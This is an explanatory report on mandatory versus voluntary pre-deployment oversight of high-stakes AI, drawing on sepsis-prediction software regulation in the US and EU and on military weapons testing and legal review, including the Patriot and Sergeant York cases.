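# Mandatory versus voluntary oversight of high-stakes AI before deployment in medicine and defence

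## What does it mean to require a check before an AI system is used?

Pre-deployment oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) means checking an AI system before hospitals use it on real patients or armed forces use it in real operations. The check may consist of laboratory tests, an inspection of the maker's documents, a clinical study or a firing-range trial. Oversight is mandatory when the law or a binding order forbids use without the check, and skipping it leads to a penalty or a block on use. It is voluntary when guidance, a pledge or a technical standard recommends the check but makers and users may skip it without legal penalty.

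Governments have not settled on either mandatory or voluntary checks. The AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI from 2024, makes checks compulsory for a long list of "high-risk" uses, but lawmakers have amended it to postpone those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the amendments, which took effect in July 2026. In the United States, the Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since 2025) adopted an AI strategy in January 2026 that prioritizes speed, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress.

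### Two systems and their stakes

Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the patient's own organs, and it is a leading cause of death among US hospital patients. Early treatment saves lives, so many hospitals run software that scans for warning signs. One example is the Epic Sepsis Model, made by the hospital-software company Epic Systems. Every 15 minutes it calculates a risk score from 0 to 100 for each patient, and a score above the hospital's threshold triggers an alert. By Epic's own count, 731 hospitals were using the second version by August 2025 (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026, *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*). Such a tool can miss a case, delaying treatment by hours while the patient's organs fail. It can also raise so many false alarms that nurses stop responding, even to the true ones.

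Both failures have occurred. The original version missed two-thirds of cases in practice, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, and staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of its alerts in 2023, partly because of their workload. The second version did better at all four health systems where Wong and colleagues tested it. Even so, with the threshold set to catch 60% of sepsis cases, only 13% to 26% of the patients it flagged had sepsis, depending on the site. Wong and colleagues advise hospitals to silence repeat alerts for a time. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a simulation of such muting in which early false alarms suppressed later alerts closer to the onset of sepsis, and the model became little better than chance at distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without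 it. That result comes from one regional health system and a version without local tuning, which might have helped.

The military counterpart is a target-recognition system on a drone. The software compares camera images with patterns from its training data and marks objects as tanks, trucks or people. Whether a human operator confirms each target depends on how the force has configured the drone. GAO examined automatic target recognition among other military uses of AI, and the department had reported 378 uses of AI of all kinds by February 2026. The software can label an ambulance or a farm vehicle as a military one, and the drone may then strike people who have no part in the fighting. It can also mistake a friendly vehicle for an enemy one, or miss an enemy vehicle that is about to fire on the soldiers who rely on the software.

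Whether an AI system is "high-stakes" depends on more than its chance of error, since film recommenders err constantly and nobody proposes to license them. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 7* sets out what the European Commission must weigh before it adds a new use to the AI Act's high-risk list. Three of the criteria matter most here: how intense the harm could be and how many people it could reach, whether it can be reversed, and whether the people exposed can reasonably opt out. The Commission may not treat harm to health or safety as easily reversible. Opting out is rarely possible for a patient in an emergency department, who does not choose the hospital's software, or for a person beneath a drone. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so its criteria have no legal force over the drone, but they describe its risks well. The criteria also include the size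 and likelihood of the benefit, which matters because holding back a sepsis tool that works means losing lives it would have saved.

### Degrees of obligation

There are several degrees of obligation between suggesting a check and banning the use of unreviewed systems. They differ in who has to prove what, and in what happens to a maker who skips the check.

Published guidance has the least force. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, including software that counts as a device, issues many guidance documents explaining how it interprets the law. Under *Good guidance practices* (2019), the FDA regulation governing these documents, guidance binds neither the public nor the agency. It may use words such as "must" or "shall" only to describe a duty that already exists in a statute or regulation. A maker who ignores guidance breaks no rule and does not have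 to justify doing so, but whatever the maker does instead must still satisfy the underlying law. Firms still have a practical reason to follow guidance, because FDA staff need a justification and a supervisor's agreement to depart from it.

When a maker declares that its own system complies, it both provides the evidence and judges it. The European Commission's *Article 43* prescribes this route, known as internal control, for most of the high-risk uses that the AI Act lists. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the Act's requirements, and verifies its design and development process. No outside body takes part. Skipping the procedure will still be unlawful once the duties start, and regulators will be able to order a system off the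 market.

Third-party certification requires the maker to convince an outside assessor that its product meets the requirements. In Europe the assessor is usually a "notified body", an organisation designated by a national authority to examine products. The European Commission's *Annex VII* describes the procedure for AI. The maker applies, and the body examines its quality management system and technical documentation, then continues to monitor the maker afterwards. A maker without a certificate may not sell the product if the law requires one, and loses business if only customers require it. European law requires certification for only some AI systems. Makers of biometric systems, such as face recognition, need a notified body when they have not fully applied official technical standards. For AI inside products that other EU safety laws already cover, those laws determine whether outside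 assessment is needed, and the 2026 amendments state that the presence of AI does not by itself oblige a manufacturer to seek it.

A duty of notice goes further in one respect, since the maker must notify the state before selling anything and breaks the law if it sells without doing so. The maker may then go ahead unless the regulator objects in time. US drug law once came close to this. *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for licensing the most capable AI models, recounts how a liquid medicine killed more than 100 people in 1937 after the manufacturer's laboratory had checked its flavour, appearance and fragrance but not its toxicity. A 1938 law then required firms to submit evidence that a new drug was safe, and gave the FDA 60 days to refuse it. Such a rule splits the burden of proof, because the firm must first provide evidence but the regulator must find any flaw before the deadline.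 If an overworked regulator doesn't respond in time, the firm can go ahead.

*Certified Safe* uses the term "approval regulation" for rules that bar a firm from marketing a product until a regulator has explicitly accepted tests that demonstrate its safety. The firm has to show that the product is safe, and it cannot sell the product if the regulator has not answered. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates new aircraft types this way. It agrees a set of ground and flight tests with the manufacturer, then verifies the results before production. The FDA requires this kind of approval for some devices and uses less demanding routes for others.

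### Compulsory, independent, or early

People often treat three questions about oversight as one: whether a check is compulsory, whether the reviewer is independent, and whether the check comes before or after use. A reviewer is independent if that person or body neither built the system nor gains from its early deployment. Almost every combination of answers to the three questions exists in practice.

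| Check | Compulsory? | Independent of the maker? | Before or after use? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal control under the EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties start | No | Before |
| Study of Epic's second sepsis model at four health systems | No | Yes | After |
| US AI developers' own safety tests, as of 2024 | No | No | Before |
| Providers' reports of serious incidents under the EU AI Act | Yes, once the duties start | No | After |
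| FAA certification of a new aircraft type | Yes | Yes | Before |

The sepsis study shows why it matters who performs a check, when they do it, and whether the law requires it. University and hospital researchers, not Epic, analysed more than 227,000 patient encounters and published both favourable and unfavourable results. Hospitals probably learned more from it than they would have from a compulsory declaration by the maker. But no law required the study, and it appeared in February 2026, about four years after Epic released the model. If a law makes a check mandatory without specifying who performs it, the result may be a self-assessment. Requiring independence doesn't solve the problem if the timing is left open, because hundreds of hospitals may already be using the tool by the time an excellent study appears.

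Examiners also differ in how independent they are. Under the AI Act, a maker that needs a notified body can generally choose which one, so these bodies compete for makers' business and have some reason to be accommodating. This makes them less independent than a public agency, though agencies also face pressure.

### Before harm and after it

Lawyers and economists call a control *ex ante* if it operates before harm occurs and *ex post* if it operates afterwards. Pre-deployment review is ex ante. Incident reports and recalls come after use has begun, but the main ex post control is liability, the legal duty to compensate people for harm one has caused. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2008) distinguishes two basic rules. Under strict liability, an injurer always pays for the harm. Under the more common negligence rule, an injurer pays only if a court finds that it took too little care.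 Neither rule requires testing, but the prospect of paying gives a firm a reason to test.

If a patient died after a sepsis tool failed to raise an alert, the negligence rule would require the family to show that the hospital or the software company had been careless, and that an alert would have made a difference. *Liability regimes in the age of AI* (2022) uses a series of cases to illustrate how hard it can be, even for a technical expert, to prove fault, defect or causation when the product is an AI system.

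Legal scholars disagree about which approach should be the norm for AI. *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) reviews the case for ex ante rules, chiefly that they can prevent harm, whereas lawsuits only compensate for it. *The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (2023) objects that regulation has usually followed technology, and that development has been restricted in advance only in exceptional cases such as nuclear technology and human cloning. That list of exceptions seems too short given the rules for medicines and aircraft, although those rules restrict sale more than research. A country can also combine regulation with liability, which Shavell (1984), in *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, concluded is generally better than relying on either alone.

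### Regulating sellers and regulating oneself

In medicine, the body that enforces the rule is usually separate from the one that wants the product. When a private company sells a sepsis tool to a hospital, for example, a regulator that is neither buyer nor seller can forbid the sale. The separation is not complete, because governments own some hospitals and some hospitals write their own software.

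In defence, the state orders a system such as a drone, operates it, writes the rules on testing it, and sometimes manufactures it too. "Mandatory" therefore usually means a rule that the armed forces have imposed on themselves. Such a rule can be strict, and subordinates who ignore it can face discipline, but senior leaders can change it, whereas a medical device company cannot change the FDA's procedures. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported in November on a memo in which the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, set out to reform the department's own lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding counter-drone weapons.

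Roles also overlap within the department. According to GAO, its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer is mainly responsible for developing and deploying AI and also oversees whether the department uses it responsibly, so this oversight is not independent in the sense above. Officials told the auditors that AI projects, including weapons, do not always closely follow the department's guidelines, according to NPR's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). *Governance as a “Blocker”*, a legal commentary on the January strategy, describes a further risk in combining broad authority to waive oversight with a shrinking procurement staff that is less able to judge when a waiver is sensible.

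Militaries face some outside constraints. Treaties require many states to review new weapons for legality, and a legislature can bind a defence ministry by statute. A US Senate panel approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but a panel's vote does not make law. GAO can only make recommendations, and its October report suggested that Congress consider directing the department to carry out those it had already made on AI.

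## Why must medical devices be reviewed before sale?

Until 1976, a US company could sell a heart valve or a pacemaker without first showing that it was safe. New medicines had needed a safety review since 1938, and Congress reused much of the reasoning behind that review when it wrote the law on devices. Each extension of the law followed a disaster, and congressional and FDA records describe what lawmakers believed had gone wrong.

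### Medicines in 1938 and 1962

The Food and Drugs Act of 1906 allowed officials to act against impure or fraudulent medicines already on sale, but it did not require manufacturers to test anything for safety. The medicine behind the 1937 deaths was sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug, which the Massengill company had dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poisonous antifreeze chemical. Most of the victims were children, according to an FDA overview. Analysts found exactly the ingredients the company had stated. According to The Scientist's *The Elixir Tragedy, 1937*, Massengill's only offence was to call the product an "elixir", a name the rules reserved for drugs containing ethanol.

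A bill to replace the 1906 Act had stalled in Congress. FDA Consumer's *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (1981) recounts how the deaths hastened the bill's passage the following year. The case for requiring proof of safety before sale was that seizing a poison stops further sales but does nothing for people who have already swallowed it. Wax's *Elixirs, diluents, and the passage of the 1938 Federal Food, Drug and Cosmetic Act* (1995) describes how the FDA, which had mainly confiscated adulterated drugs, shifted more of its effort to overseeing the evaluation of new ones.

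The 1938 law let a drug go on sale if the FDA missed its deadline, and it did not require companies to show that the drug worked. Companies could also give unreviewed drugs to doctors as experimental products, with little supervision. Thalidomide, a sedative that many pregnant women took for nausea in Europe and elsewhere around 1960, caused severe limb defects in thousands of babies. It never went on general sale in the United States, because an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, kept asking for better safety evidence. But the US company did distribute tablets to doctors under the experimental exception.

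In October 1962 Congress passed the Kefauver-Harris amendments, which required drug companies to provide evidence of efficacy, according to The Scientist. The amendments also made the FDA's explicit approval a condition of sale and tightened the rules on experimental drugs. The efficacy requirement came from Senator Estes Kefauver's earlier inquiry into the drug industry, which had examined high prices and companies' unproven claims for their products. The thalidomide disaster was about safety rather than efficacy, but it gave the amendments the votes to pass.

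### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 amendments

The 1938 Act also brought medical devices under federal law for the first time. The Senate Committee on Labor and Public Welfare's report on the later device bill, *Medical Device Amendments of 1975* (1975), explains that the FDA gained the same basic powers over devices as over drugs, except the power to require clearance before sale. Many legitimate devices of the 1930s were simple, and an expert user could tell whether one was working. Congress worried more about quack machines and false labels.

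Without premarket review, the FDA had to find a bad device on the market and prove its case in court. The Spectochrome, for example, was a cabinet holding a 1,000-watt lamp and coloured glass slides, which its promoter sold as a treatment for diabetes, cancer, tuberculosis and syphilis. The government won a thirty-day trial and a court order against the lamp, but the promoter kept shipping it until a criminal conviction forced him to stop. The FDA later spent five years and about half a million dollars removing the Relaxicisor, a slimming aid that hundreds of thousands of people had bought. It sent electric shocks through the muscles and could aggravate gastrointestinal and other disorders.

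By then devices had also become harder to judge. Pacemakers, dialysis machines and artificial heart valves had arrived since the war, and the committee observed that even skilled health professionals often could not tell whether one was defective. A government panel under Theodore Cooper, director of the National Heart and Lung Institute, searched the scientific literature in 1969 and 1970 for injuries from devices. It found about 10,000, of which 731 were fatal. Heart valves accounted for 512 of the deaths and pacemakers for 89. Intrauterine devices (IUDs), contraceptives placed in the womb, accounted for 10 deaths and 8,000 injuries. The panel did not report how many patients the same devices had saved, or how many of the injuries a review before sale would have prevented, so its figures are stronger evidence that devices caused harm than that such a review was the remedy.

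Two million American women used the Dalkon Shield, an IUD, before its hazards, which included fatal infections, became known. At a Senate hearing in January 1975, every witness, including the FDA's commissioner, testified that a device law could have prevented many of the deaths and much of the illness. An army doctor had told an earlier hearing that he could bend a paper clip into an IUD and start inserting it into women without telling them it was untested or informing the FDA.

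The Senate committee gave several reasons for acting. Existing law put the burden of proof on the government, and suspect products stayed on sale during lengthy court cases. Buyers, including doctors, could no longer judge complex devices for themselves. Ineffective devices also did harm, because patients who trusted them might put off proper treatment. Because of this risk, lawmakers had a safety reason to require evidence that a device works.

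Opposition to the bill was mild. A panel of industry representatives said it basically agreed with the main provisions, though a dental trade group warned that costly clearance would hold back improvements to products with little potential for harm. Testimony from Joel Noble, who directed a research institute on emergency care, was more awkward for the bill. He said that operator error caused device problems most often, followed by poor maintenance in hospitals, and that both did so more often than flaws in design or manufacture, which are what premarket review mainly addresses. The committee responded by asking the FDA to judge each device in relation to its users' skill and to restrict some devices to specialists.

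The committee also declined to require the fullest review, premarket review, for every device. Such review was to apply only where no more practical means would reduce the risk, though the committee rejected the administration's wish to confine it to devices for life-threatening situations. Peter Barton Hutt, then the FDA's chief counsel, helped draft the compromise text. He recalls in MD+DI's *The Tragedy That Stalled Medical Device Regulation* that it had to satisfy FDA policy while accommodating some of industry's concerns. President Ford signed the Medical Device Amendments on 28 May 1976, the last day he could. A White House memo (1976) had described the bill as the first amendment on devices since 1938.

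### Classes and routes to market

The U.S. *Medical Device Amendments of 1976* divide devices into three classes according to the controls needed to provide "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. Class I devices, such as bandages, need only the general controls that apply to every device. These include registering with the FDA, following good manufacturing practice, labelling the product truthfully and reporting injuries. Class II devices also need rules written for their type. The 1976 law called for performance standards, and a 1990 amendment broadened these into "special controls", which can include required tests and warnings.

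A device belongs in class III if neither set of controls can provide that assurance on the available evidence, and the device supports life, is of substantial importance in preventing impaired health, or poses a potentially unreasonable risk of injury. Many implants are in this class. A new type of device starts in class III by default, whatever its actual risk, unless the maker can link it to a device already on sale.

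Most class I products and some in class II can go on sale without any FDA review, although their makers must still follow the general controls. The usual route for the rest is 510(k) clearance, named after a section of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The maker must notify the FDA before sale, name a "predicate" (a similar device already lawfully on the market), and show that the new device has the same intended use. If the technology differs, the maker must also supply data showing that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different kinds of safety question. Laboratory and software tests are often enough. Because each device is compared with an earlier one, a weakness in the evidence for one device can carry over to its successors. Researchers have used recall records to study how often this matters.

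De Novo classification is for new types of device that have no predicate but do not need class III treatment. The maker submits evidence on the device's benefits and risks and proposes controls to manage the risks. If the FDA agrees, it places the device in class I or II and writes a definition of the new type. Other makers can then name that device as their predicate. Since 2012, makers have been able to request De Novo classification without first failing a 510(k) review.

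Class III devices generally need premarket approval, the most demanding route. Under the 1976 Act, the maker must submit full reports of every investigation into the device's safety and effectiveness that it knows of or reasonably should know of, including unfavourable ones. It must also describe the components, manufacturing methods and proposed labelling. The FDA judges effectiveness mainly on well-controlled investigations, including clinical trials where appropriate. Unlike a 510(k) applicant, the maker must show that the device itself is safe and effective, not just that it resembles an older product.

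### Two sepsis tools under review

Sepsis software reached the market by two of these routes. Prenosis applied in May 2023 for De Novo classification of its Sepsis ImmunoScore, which uses up to 22 measurements from a patient's electronic record to assign the patient to one of four risk categories. It is for adults in hospital or an emergency department whose doctors already suspect sepsis and have ordered a blood culture, a laboratory test for infection in the blood. The FDA granted the request eleven months later, in April 2024. The statutory limit is 120 days, though the eleven months include any time the agency spent waiting for the company's answers.

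In its decision letter the FDA (2024) identified four main risks. The algorithm could place a patient in the wrong category, work poorly for some groups of patients, or receive missing or faulty data, and staff could rely on it too much or misread its output. The letter then set special controls for all software of this type. The maker must:

- test the software on data from a representative patient population, separate from the data used to develop it, and justify its method of deciding who really had sepsis;
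- report measures such as sensitivity (the share of true cases that the tool catches) and break the results down by hospital and demographic group;
- measure how the output responds to missing or slightly altered inputs;
- show that the intended users can operate the tool and interpret its results correctly;
- label the product with its test results and known limits, and with a warning against using it as the sole basis for judging whether a patient has sepsis;
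- monitor performance after sale and tell users how well the tool is currently working.

These requirements cover several of the failures that hospitals saw with Epic's unreviewed first model, such as poor accuracy at new sites. The maker does not have to show that patients survive more often when a hospital uses the software.

*FDA-authorized AI/ML tool for sepsis prediction*, by Bhargava, López-Espina and colleagues, gives the ImmunoScore's test results as a likelihood ratio for each risk category. This ratio is the proportion of patients with sepsis who fall into the category divided by the proportion of patients without sepsis who do. It ranged from 0.1 for the low-risk category to 8.3 for the very-high-risk category. If one in five patients with a blood culture has sepsis, the odds of sepsis are 1 to 4, or 0.25. A very-high-risk result multiplies those odds by 8.3 to about 2.1, a probability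 of roughly 67%. A low-risk result cuts the probability to about 2%. In the study's external test group, no low-risk patients died in hospital, compared with 18.2% of very-high-risk patients.

Once the ImmunoScore had created the category, a competitor could use it as a predicate. The FDA cleared the Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device through the 510(k) route on 30 April 2026. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) reproduces the clearance letter and the company's comparison of the two products. The ImmunoScore makes a single prediction about a patient whose doctor already suspects sepsis, while Bayesian Health's software uses 115 inputs to monitor nearly all adult patients continuously from arrival, whether or not anyone suspects sepsis. The FDA still found them substantially equivalent because both estimate the risk of sepsis within 24 hours to aid clinical judgement.

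The special controls meant that Bayesian Health could not rely on resemblance alone. According to Innolitics, the company tested the software on 7,732 hospital stays at four hospitals. The software flagged 79.4% of the stays with sepsis and correctly left 89.5% of the others unflagged. Only about 3% of the stays involved sepsis, so most flags were false alarms and just 11.7% were correct. Clearance therefore ensures that someone has measured the false alarm rate and that the buyer can find it, even though the rate may be high.

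Hospitals were already using sepsis-warning software before these decisions. CIDRAP's *FDA clears first AI-based early warning system for sepsis* describes a 2022 study of Bayesian Health's system, published four years before clearance, that covered more than 764,000 patient encounters at five hospitals. Sepsis patients were 18% less likely to die when clinicians acted on the alerts, although clinicians who respond promptly may also give better care in other ways. The FDA authorised the ImmunoScore through the De Novo route, which is open only when no lawfully marketed device can serve as a predicate, although Epic's second model had by then been on the market for about two years.

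### Clinical software that escapes review

Part of the explanation is that the law on clinical software was unclear for years. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 removed some "clinical decision support" from the legal definition of a device. This is software that helps a health professional to decide on a patient's care. Software outside the definition needs no FDA review and is exempt from the general controls as well. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), the agency's current guidance, sets out the four conditions in the statute, all of which a software function must meet:

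1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory diagnostic devices, or patterns or signals from equipment that takes measurements from the body.
2. Its purpose is to display, analyse or print medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or a clinical guideline.
3. Its purpose is to support or give recommendations to a health professional. Software that advises patients directly does not qualify.
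4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that the professional does not have to rely primarily on the software.

The fourth condition contains the main justification for the exclusion. If a doctor can see why the software recommends an antibiotic and has time to disagree, the doctor acts as the check on the software. That reasoning fails when the doctor cannot follow the software's logic or has only minutes to act. At a public briefing on *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), FDA staff cited automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a computer's suggestion, and said it grows stronger in urgent situations.

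For some time the FDA read the conditions more strictly than many companies had expected. Under its 2022 guidance, software that analyses patient information to detect sepsis and raises an alarm is a device. MedTech Dive reported that the regulatory status of such predictive tools had previously been unclear and that several were already in use. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the senator who now chairs the Senate health committee, objected that the FDA had added conditions with no basis in the statute and was inhibiting innovation.

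The FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version with further changes on 29 January. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, found it unusual that the agency had not asked for public comment on a change of this size.

The most important change concerns software that gives one answer instead of a list of options. The FDA still holds that a single specific output fails the third condition, which makes the software a device. But if only one answer is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions, the agency now intends to exercise enforcement discretion, which means it will not enforce the legal requirements for devices. Those requirements remain in law, and the agency could change its policy without a new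 statute.

Small differences in function determine whether a product needs review. Software that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart disease from weight, smoking history, blood pressure and a blood test can go without review. If it predicts an event within the next 24 hours, it needs review, because the doctor may not have time to examine how it reached the prediction. Software that proposes a diagnosis from a radiologist's written findings can also go without review, but would need review if it analysed the scan itself. FDA staff added that a program built on a large language model, the technology behind chatbots, could meet the fourth condition if it let the professional examine the basis for its advice.

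The sepsis alarm is still a device under the new guidance. It gives a specific diagnostic output and supports an urgent decision, so it fails the third and fourth conditions, and the enforcement policy does not cover it. On that reading, Epic's model also seems to need review, but guidance is not binding, so a company that reads the statute differently could argue its case in court.

The FDA's list of authorised AI-enabled devices had 1,614 entries in its update of 4 September 2026, about three-quarters of them in radiology, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026). A year earlier there were 1,451. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (2026), from The Medical Futurist, notes that none of the listed devices uses generative AI or a large language model. Radiology's share is high partly because software that analyses images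 can never qualify for the legal exclusion for decision-support software. The list is also a poor measure of how much AI hospitals use, because it omits excluded software and tools whose makers never applied for authorisation.

### Europe's notified bodies and the PIP fraud

From the 1990s, EU directives required makers of all but the lowest-risk devices to obtain a certificate from a notified body before they could apply the CE mark and sell across the EU. The manufacturer paid the notified body to examine the device, and no European agency equivalent to the FDA examined it.

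The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) exposed the limits of that arrangement. It held a certificate for breast implants filled with medical-grade silicone, but for years it filled most of them with cheaper industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland of Germany, inspected the company's quality system and paperwork on visits announced in advance, and staff hid the industrial silicone before the inspectors came. French authorities found the fraud in 2010, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then hundreds of thousands of women around the world had the implants. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the directive did not generally require notified bodies to make surprise visits or test the products, unless they had evidence that a device might not comply.

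PIP had passed a compulsory check by an outside assessor, but then made a different product from the one it had submitted. Lawmakers concluded that certification had to continue into production. The Medical Device Regulation, which the EU adopted in 2017 and began to apply in May 2021, requires notified bodies to inspect manufacturers unannounced at least once every five years. It also imposes stricter supervision on notified bodies and requires more clinical evidence from manufacturers.

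The Regulation also placed more software under outside review. Software that provides information for decisions on diagnosis or treatment is at least class IIa, the lowest class for which such software needs review by a notified body. It moves up to class IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to class III if it could cause death or irreversible harm. A sepsis alarm would probably be in class IIb or III. The EU has nothing comparable to the US exemption for software whose reasoning a doctor can check, so some products that US hospitals can buy without any review need a certificate in Europe.

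### What the AI Act adds for medical devices

The EU will apply the AI Act in addition to device law. Medical AI counts as high-risk if it is a device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs third-party assessment under the Medical Device Regulation. The maker must then manage risks specific to AI, such as bias and unpredictable behaviour. It must also check the quality of its training data, keep technical records and logs, and design the system so that people can oversee it. The notified body that examines the device also assesses these requirements, so the maker does not need an AI certificate from a second organisation.

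Medical devices fall under the later of the two postponed starting dates, 2 August 2028, a year after the original one. The amendments, published as the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), attribute the delay to late technical standards and to national authorities and assessment arrangements that were not ready.

The amendments also contain a grace period that could matter more than the delay. If a maker has lawfully sold even one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the starting date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A company with a sepsis tool therefore has a reason to launch before August 2028 and then avoid major updates, even ones that would improve the tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. The tool would still need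 its certificate under the Medical Device Regulation throughout.

The European Commission may also narrow these duties before they take effect. By August 2027 it must specify which of them it will limit for products whose own safety laws already give equal or better protection. Lawmakers removed industrial machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and left it to machinery law, but the Act still applies directly to medical devices.

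### The United Kingdom

Great Britain still regulates devices under its Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which are based on directives the EU has since replaced. "Approved bodies", supervised by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, do the work of notified bodies. Makers can also sell devices that have an EU certificate. These rules let the makers of much decision-support software place it in the lowest class and certify it themselves. The agency has proposed moving such software into higher classes, which would require an outside assessment. Northern Ireland follows the EU's Medical Device Regulation.

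## Why must weapons be tested and legally reviewed before use?

A new weapon normally goes through two checks before armed forces use it. Testers have soldiers try it under realistic conditions to find out whether it works in combat and is safe for the troops who rely on it. Lawyers review whether armed forces could use it lawfully. A weapon can pass one check and fail the other. For example, a shell filled with nerve gas may work as designed, but the Chemical Weapons Convention bans it. An anti-aircraft gun may miss its targets even though it is lawful.

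### What testing is meant to find

The Patriot is a US air-defence system that tracks objects by radar, classifies them by computer and can launch missiles automatically or on an operator's command. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. In March a missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. In April another destroyed a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

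A British board of inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria for that class were so broad that a descending aircraft could meet them. The equipment that should have identified the Tornado as friendly had probably failed. The Patriot crew was missing some of its communications equipment and had about a minute to decide. A test of the radar or the software alone would probably have missed this combination of faults.

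Operational testing is meant to catch such problems. US law defines it as a field test, under realistic conditions, to determine whether a weapon is effective and suitable for combat use by typical military users. But finding a fault does not ensure that anyone fixes it. The Defense Science Board, a Pentagon advisory panel, reported in 2005 that Patriot's trouble recognising friendly aircraft had already appeared in many training exercises.

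### Why Congress wanted an independent tester

In the early 1980s the US armed services tested their own weapons, and the Pentagon officials who supervised the tests belonged to the same organisation that developed and bought the weapons. GAO told Congress in 1983 that decision-makers were not giving test results enough weight, partly because of pressure from a programme's national priority and from special interests. The data sheets sent to Congress omitted test results and known weaknesses. In the Heritage Foundation's *Better Testing to Prevent Shoddy Weapons*, a senior congressional staffer compared the Defense Department to students who write and mark their own exams.

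This conflict of interest can distort a test even when no one is dishonest. A manager whose programme will lose money or time after a bad result has a reason to schedule fewer and easier tests and to read ambiguous results favourably. In July 1983 the Senate voted 91 to 5 to create a Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. The measure became law that September. The Director's office, DOT&E, is part of the Office of the Secretary of Defense but is separate from the officials who develop and buy weapons, and it reports to both Congress and the Secretary.

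The U.S. Code's *Title 10—Armed Forces* sets out the sequence for major weapon programmes:

1. The Director approves the plan for operational testing in writing, including its funding, before the tests begin.
2. The testers try the actual equipment. Computer modelling or a study of design documents does not count on its own. The maker's employees may not take part, except in jobs that they would also do in combat.
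3. The Director reports whether the testing was adequate and whether the results confirm that the weapon is effective and suitable for combat.
4. The defence committees of Congress receive the report in exactly the form in which the Secretary received it, though the Secretary may attach comments. Only then may the department decide to go beyond low-rate initial production, the first small batches.

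The law requires the test and the report, but the Director's verdict is not binding. The department may go into full production after an unfavourable report, as long as Congress has received it. The department may also decide to send a weapon into operations before the full-production decision, but the Director must then report as soon as practicable. An FDA reviewer can keep a class III device off the market, whereas the Director's main power is to inform the Secretary and Congress of what the tests found.

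### The Sergeant York gun

The Sergeant York, a radar-directed anti-aircraft gun, became an early test of that power. It was meant to protect front-line troops from helicopters and attack aircraft, and the Army had started producing it before the 1983 law passed. The Army planned to buy 614 guns for about $4 billion and to have the first unit ready within six and a half years. GAO's *Sergeant York* (1986) describes how the Army tried to save time by testing less than usual before production. Its contract with the maker, Ford Aerospace, let it buy batches at fixed prices on set dates, regardless of how well the gun was performing by then. The prices were good, which put pressure on officials to keep buying.

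Testers first assessed the gun in a realistic battlefield setting in 1985, its fourth year of production. In separate tests under controlled conditions, it had met 141 of 163 contract specifications. The Army concluded from the battlefield tests that the gun performed significantly better than the weapon it was to replace. The Director concluded that it was only marginally better than other available weapons, ineffective at air defence, and out of service too often to be suitable for combat. The defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, accepted the Director's view and cancelled the programme in August 1985, after the Army had received 64 guns. By then the Pentagon had paid $1.8 billion, according to Time magazine.

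Ford Aerospace replied that the gun had met the Army's contractual requirements, the Los Angeles Times (1985) reported. This was largely compatible with the Director's point, because the specifications and warranty covered only performance under controlled conditions. A gun could satisfy most of the specifications and still fail against a manoeuvring helicopter. Similarly, an AI model can score well on a fixed set of images and still fail when there is smoke, camouflage or an unfamiliar landscape.

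The decisive test came so late that it saved less money than it could have. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the government could have completed a large arsenal of the guns for almost the cost of cancelling them. Completing them would have been poor value if they did not work, but an earlier test could have avoided most of the loss. GAO criticised the hurried schedule because it left few chances to correct the gun's technical faults before the Army had committed itself. It did not blame the schedule for the faults themselves, which can occur in any complex system. The gun was also late despite the hurry. At cancellation, the Army expected the first unit to be ready in March 1987, ten years after the start, compared with an average of twelve years for seven comparable Army weapons.

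### Did independence change the tests?

GAO's *Quality of DOD Operational Testing and Reporting* found that testing was still not rigorous enough after the new office began overseeing it, and that the tests tended to make weapons look better than they were likely to be in combat.

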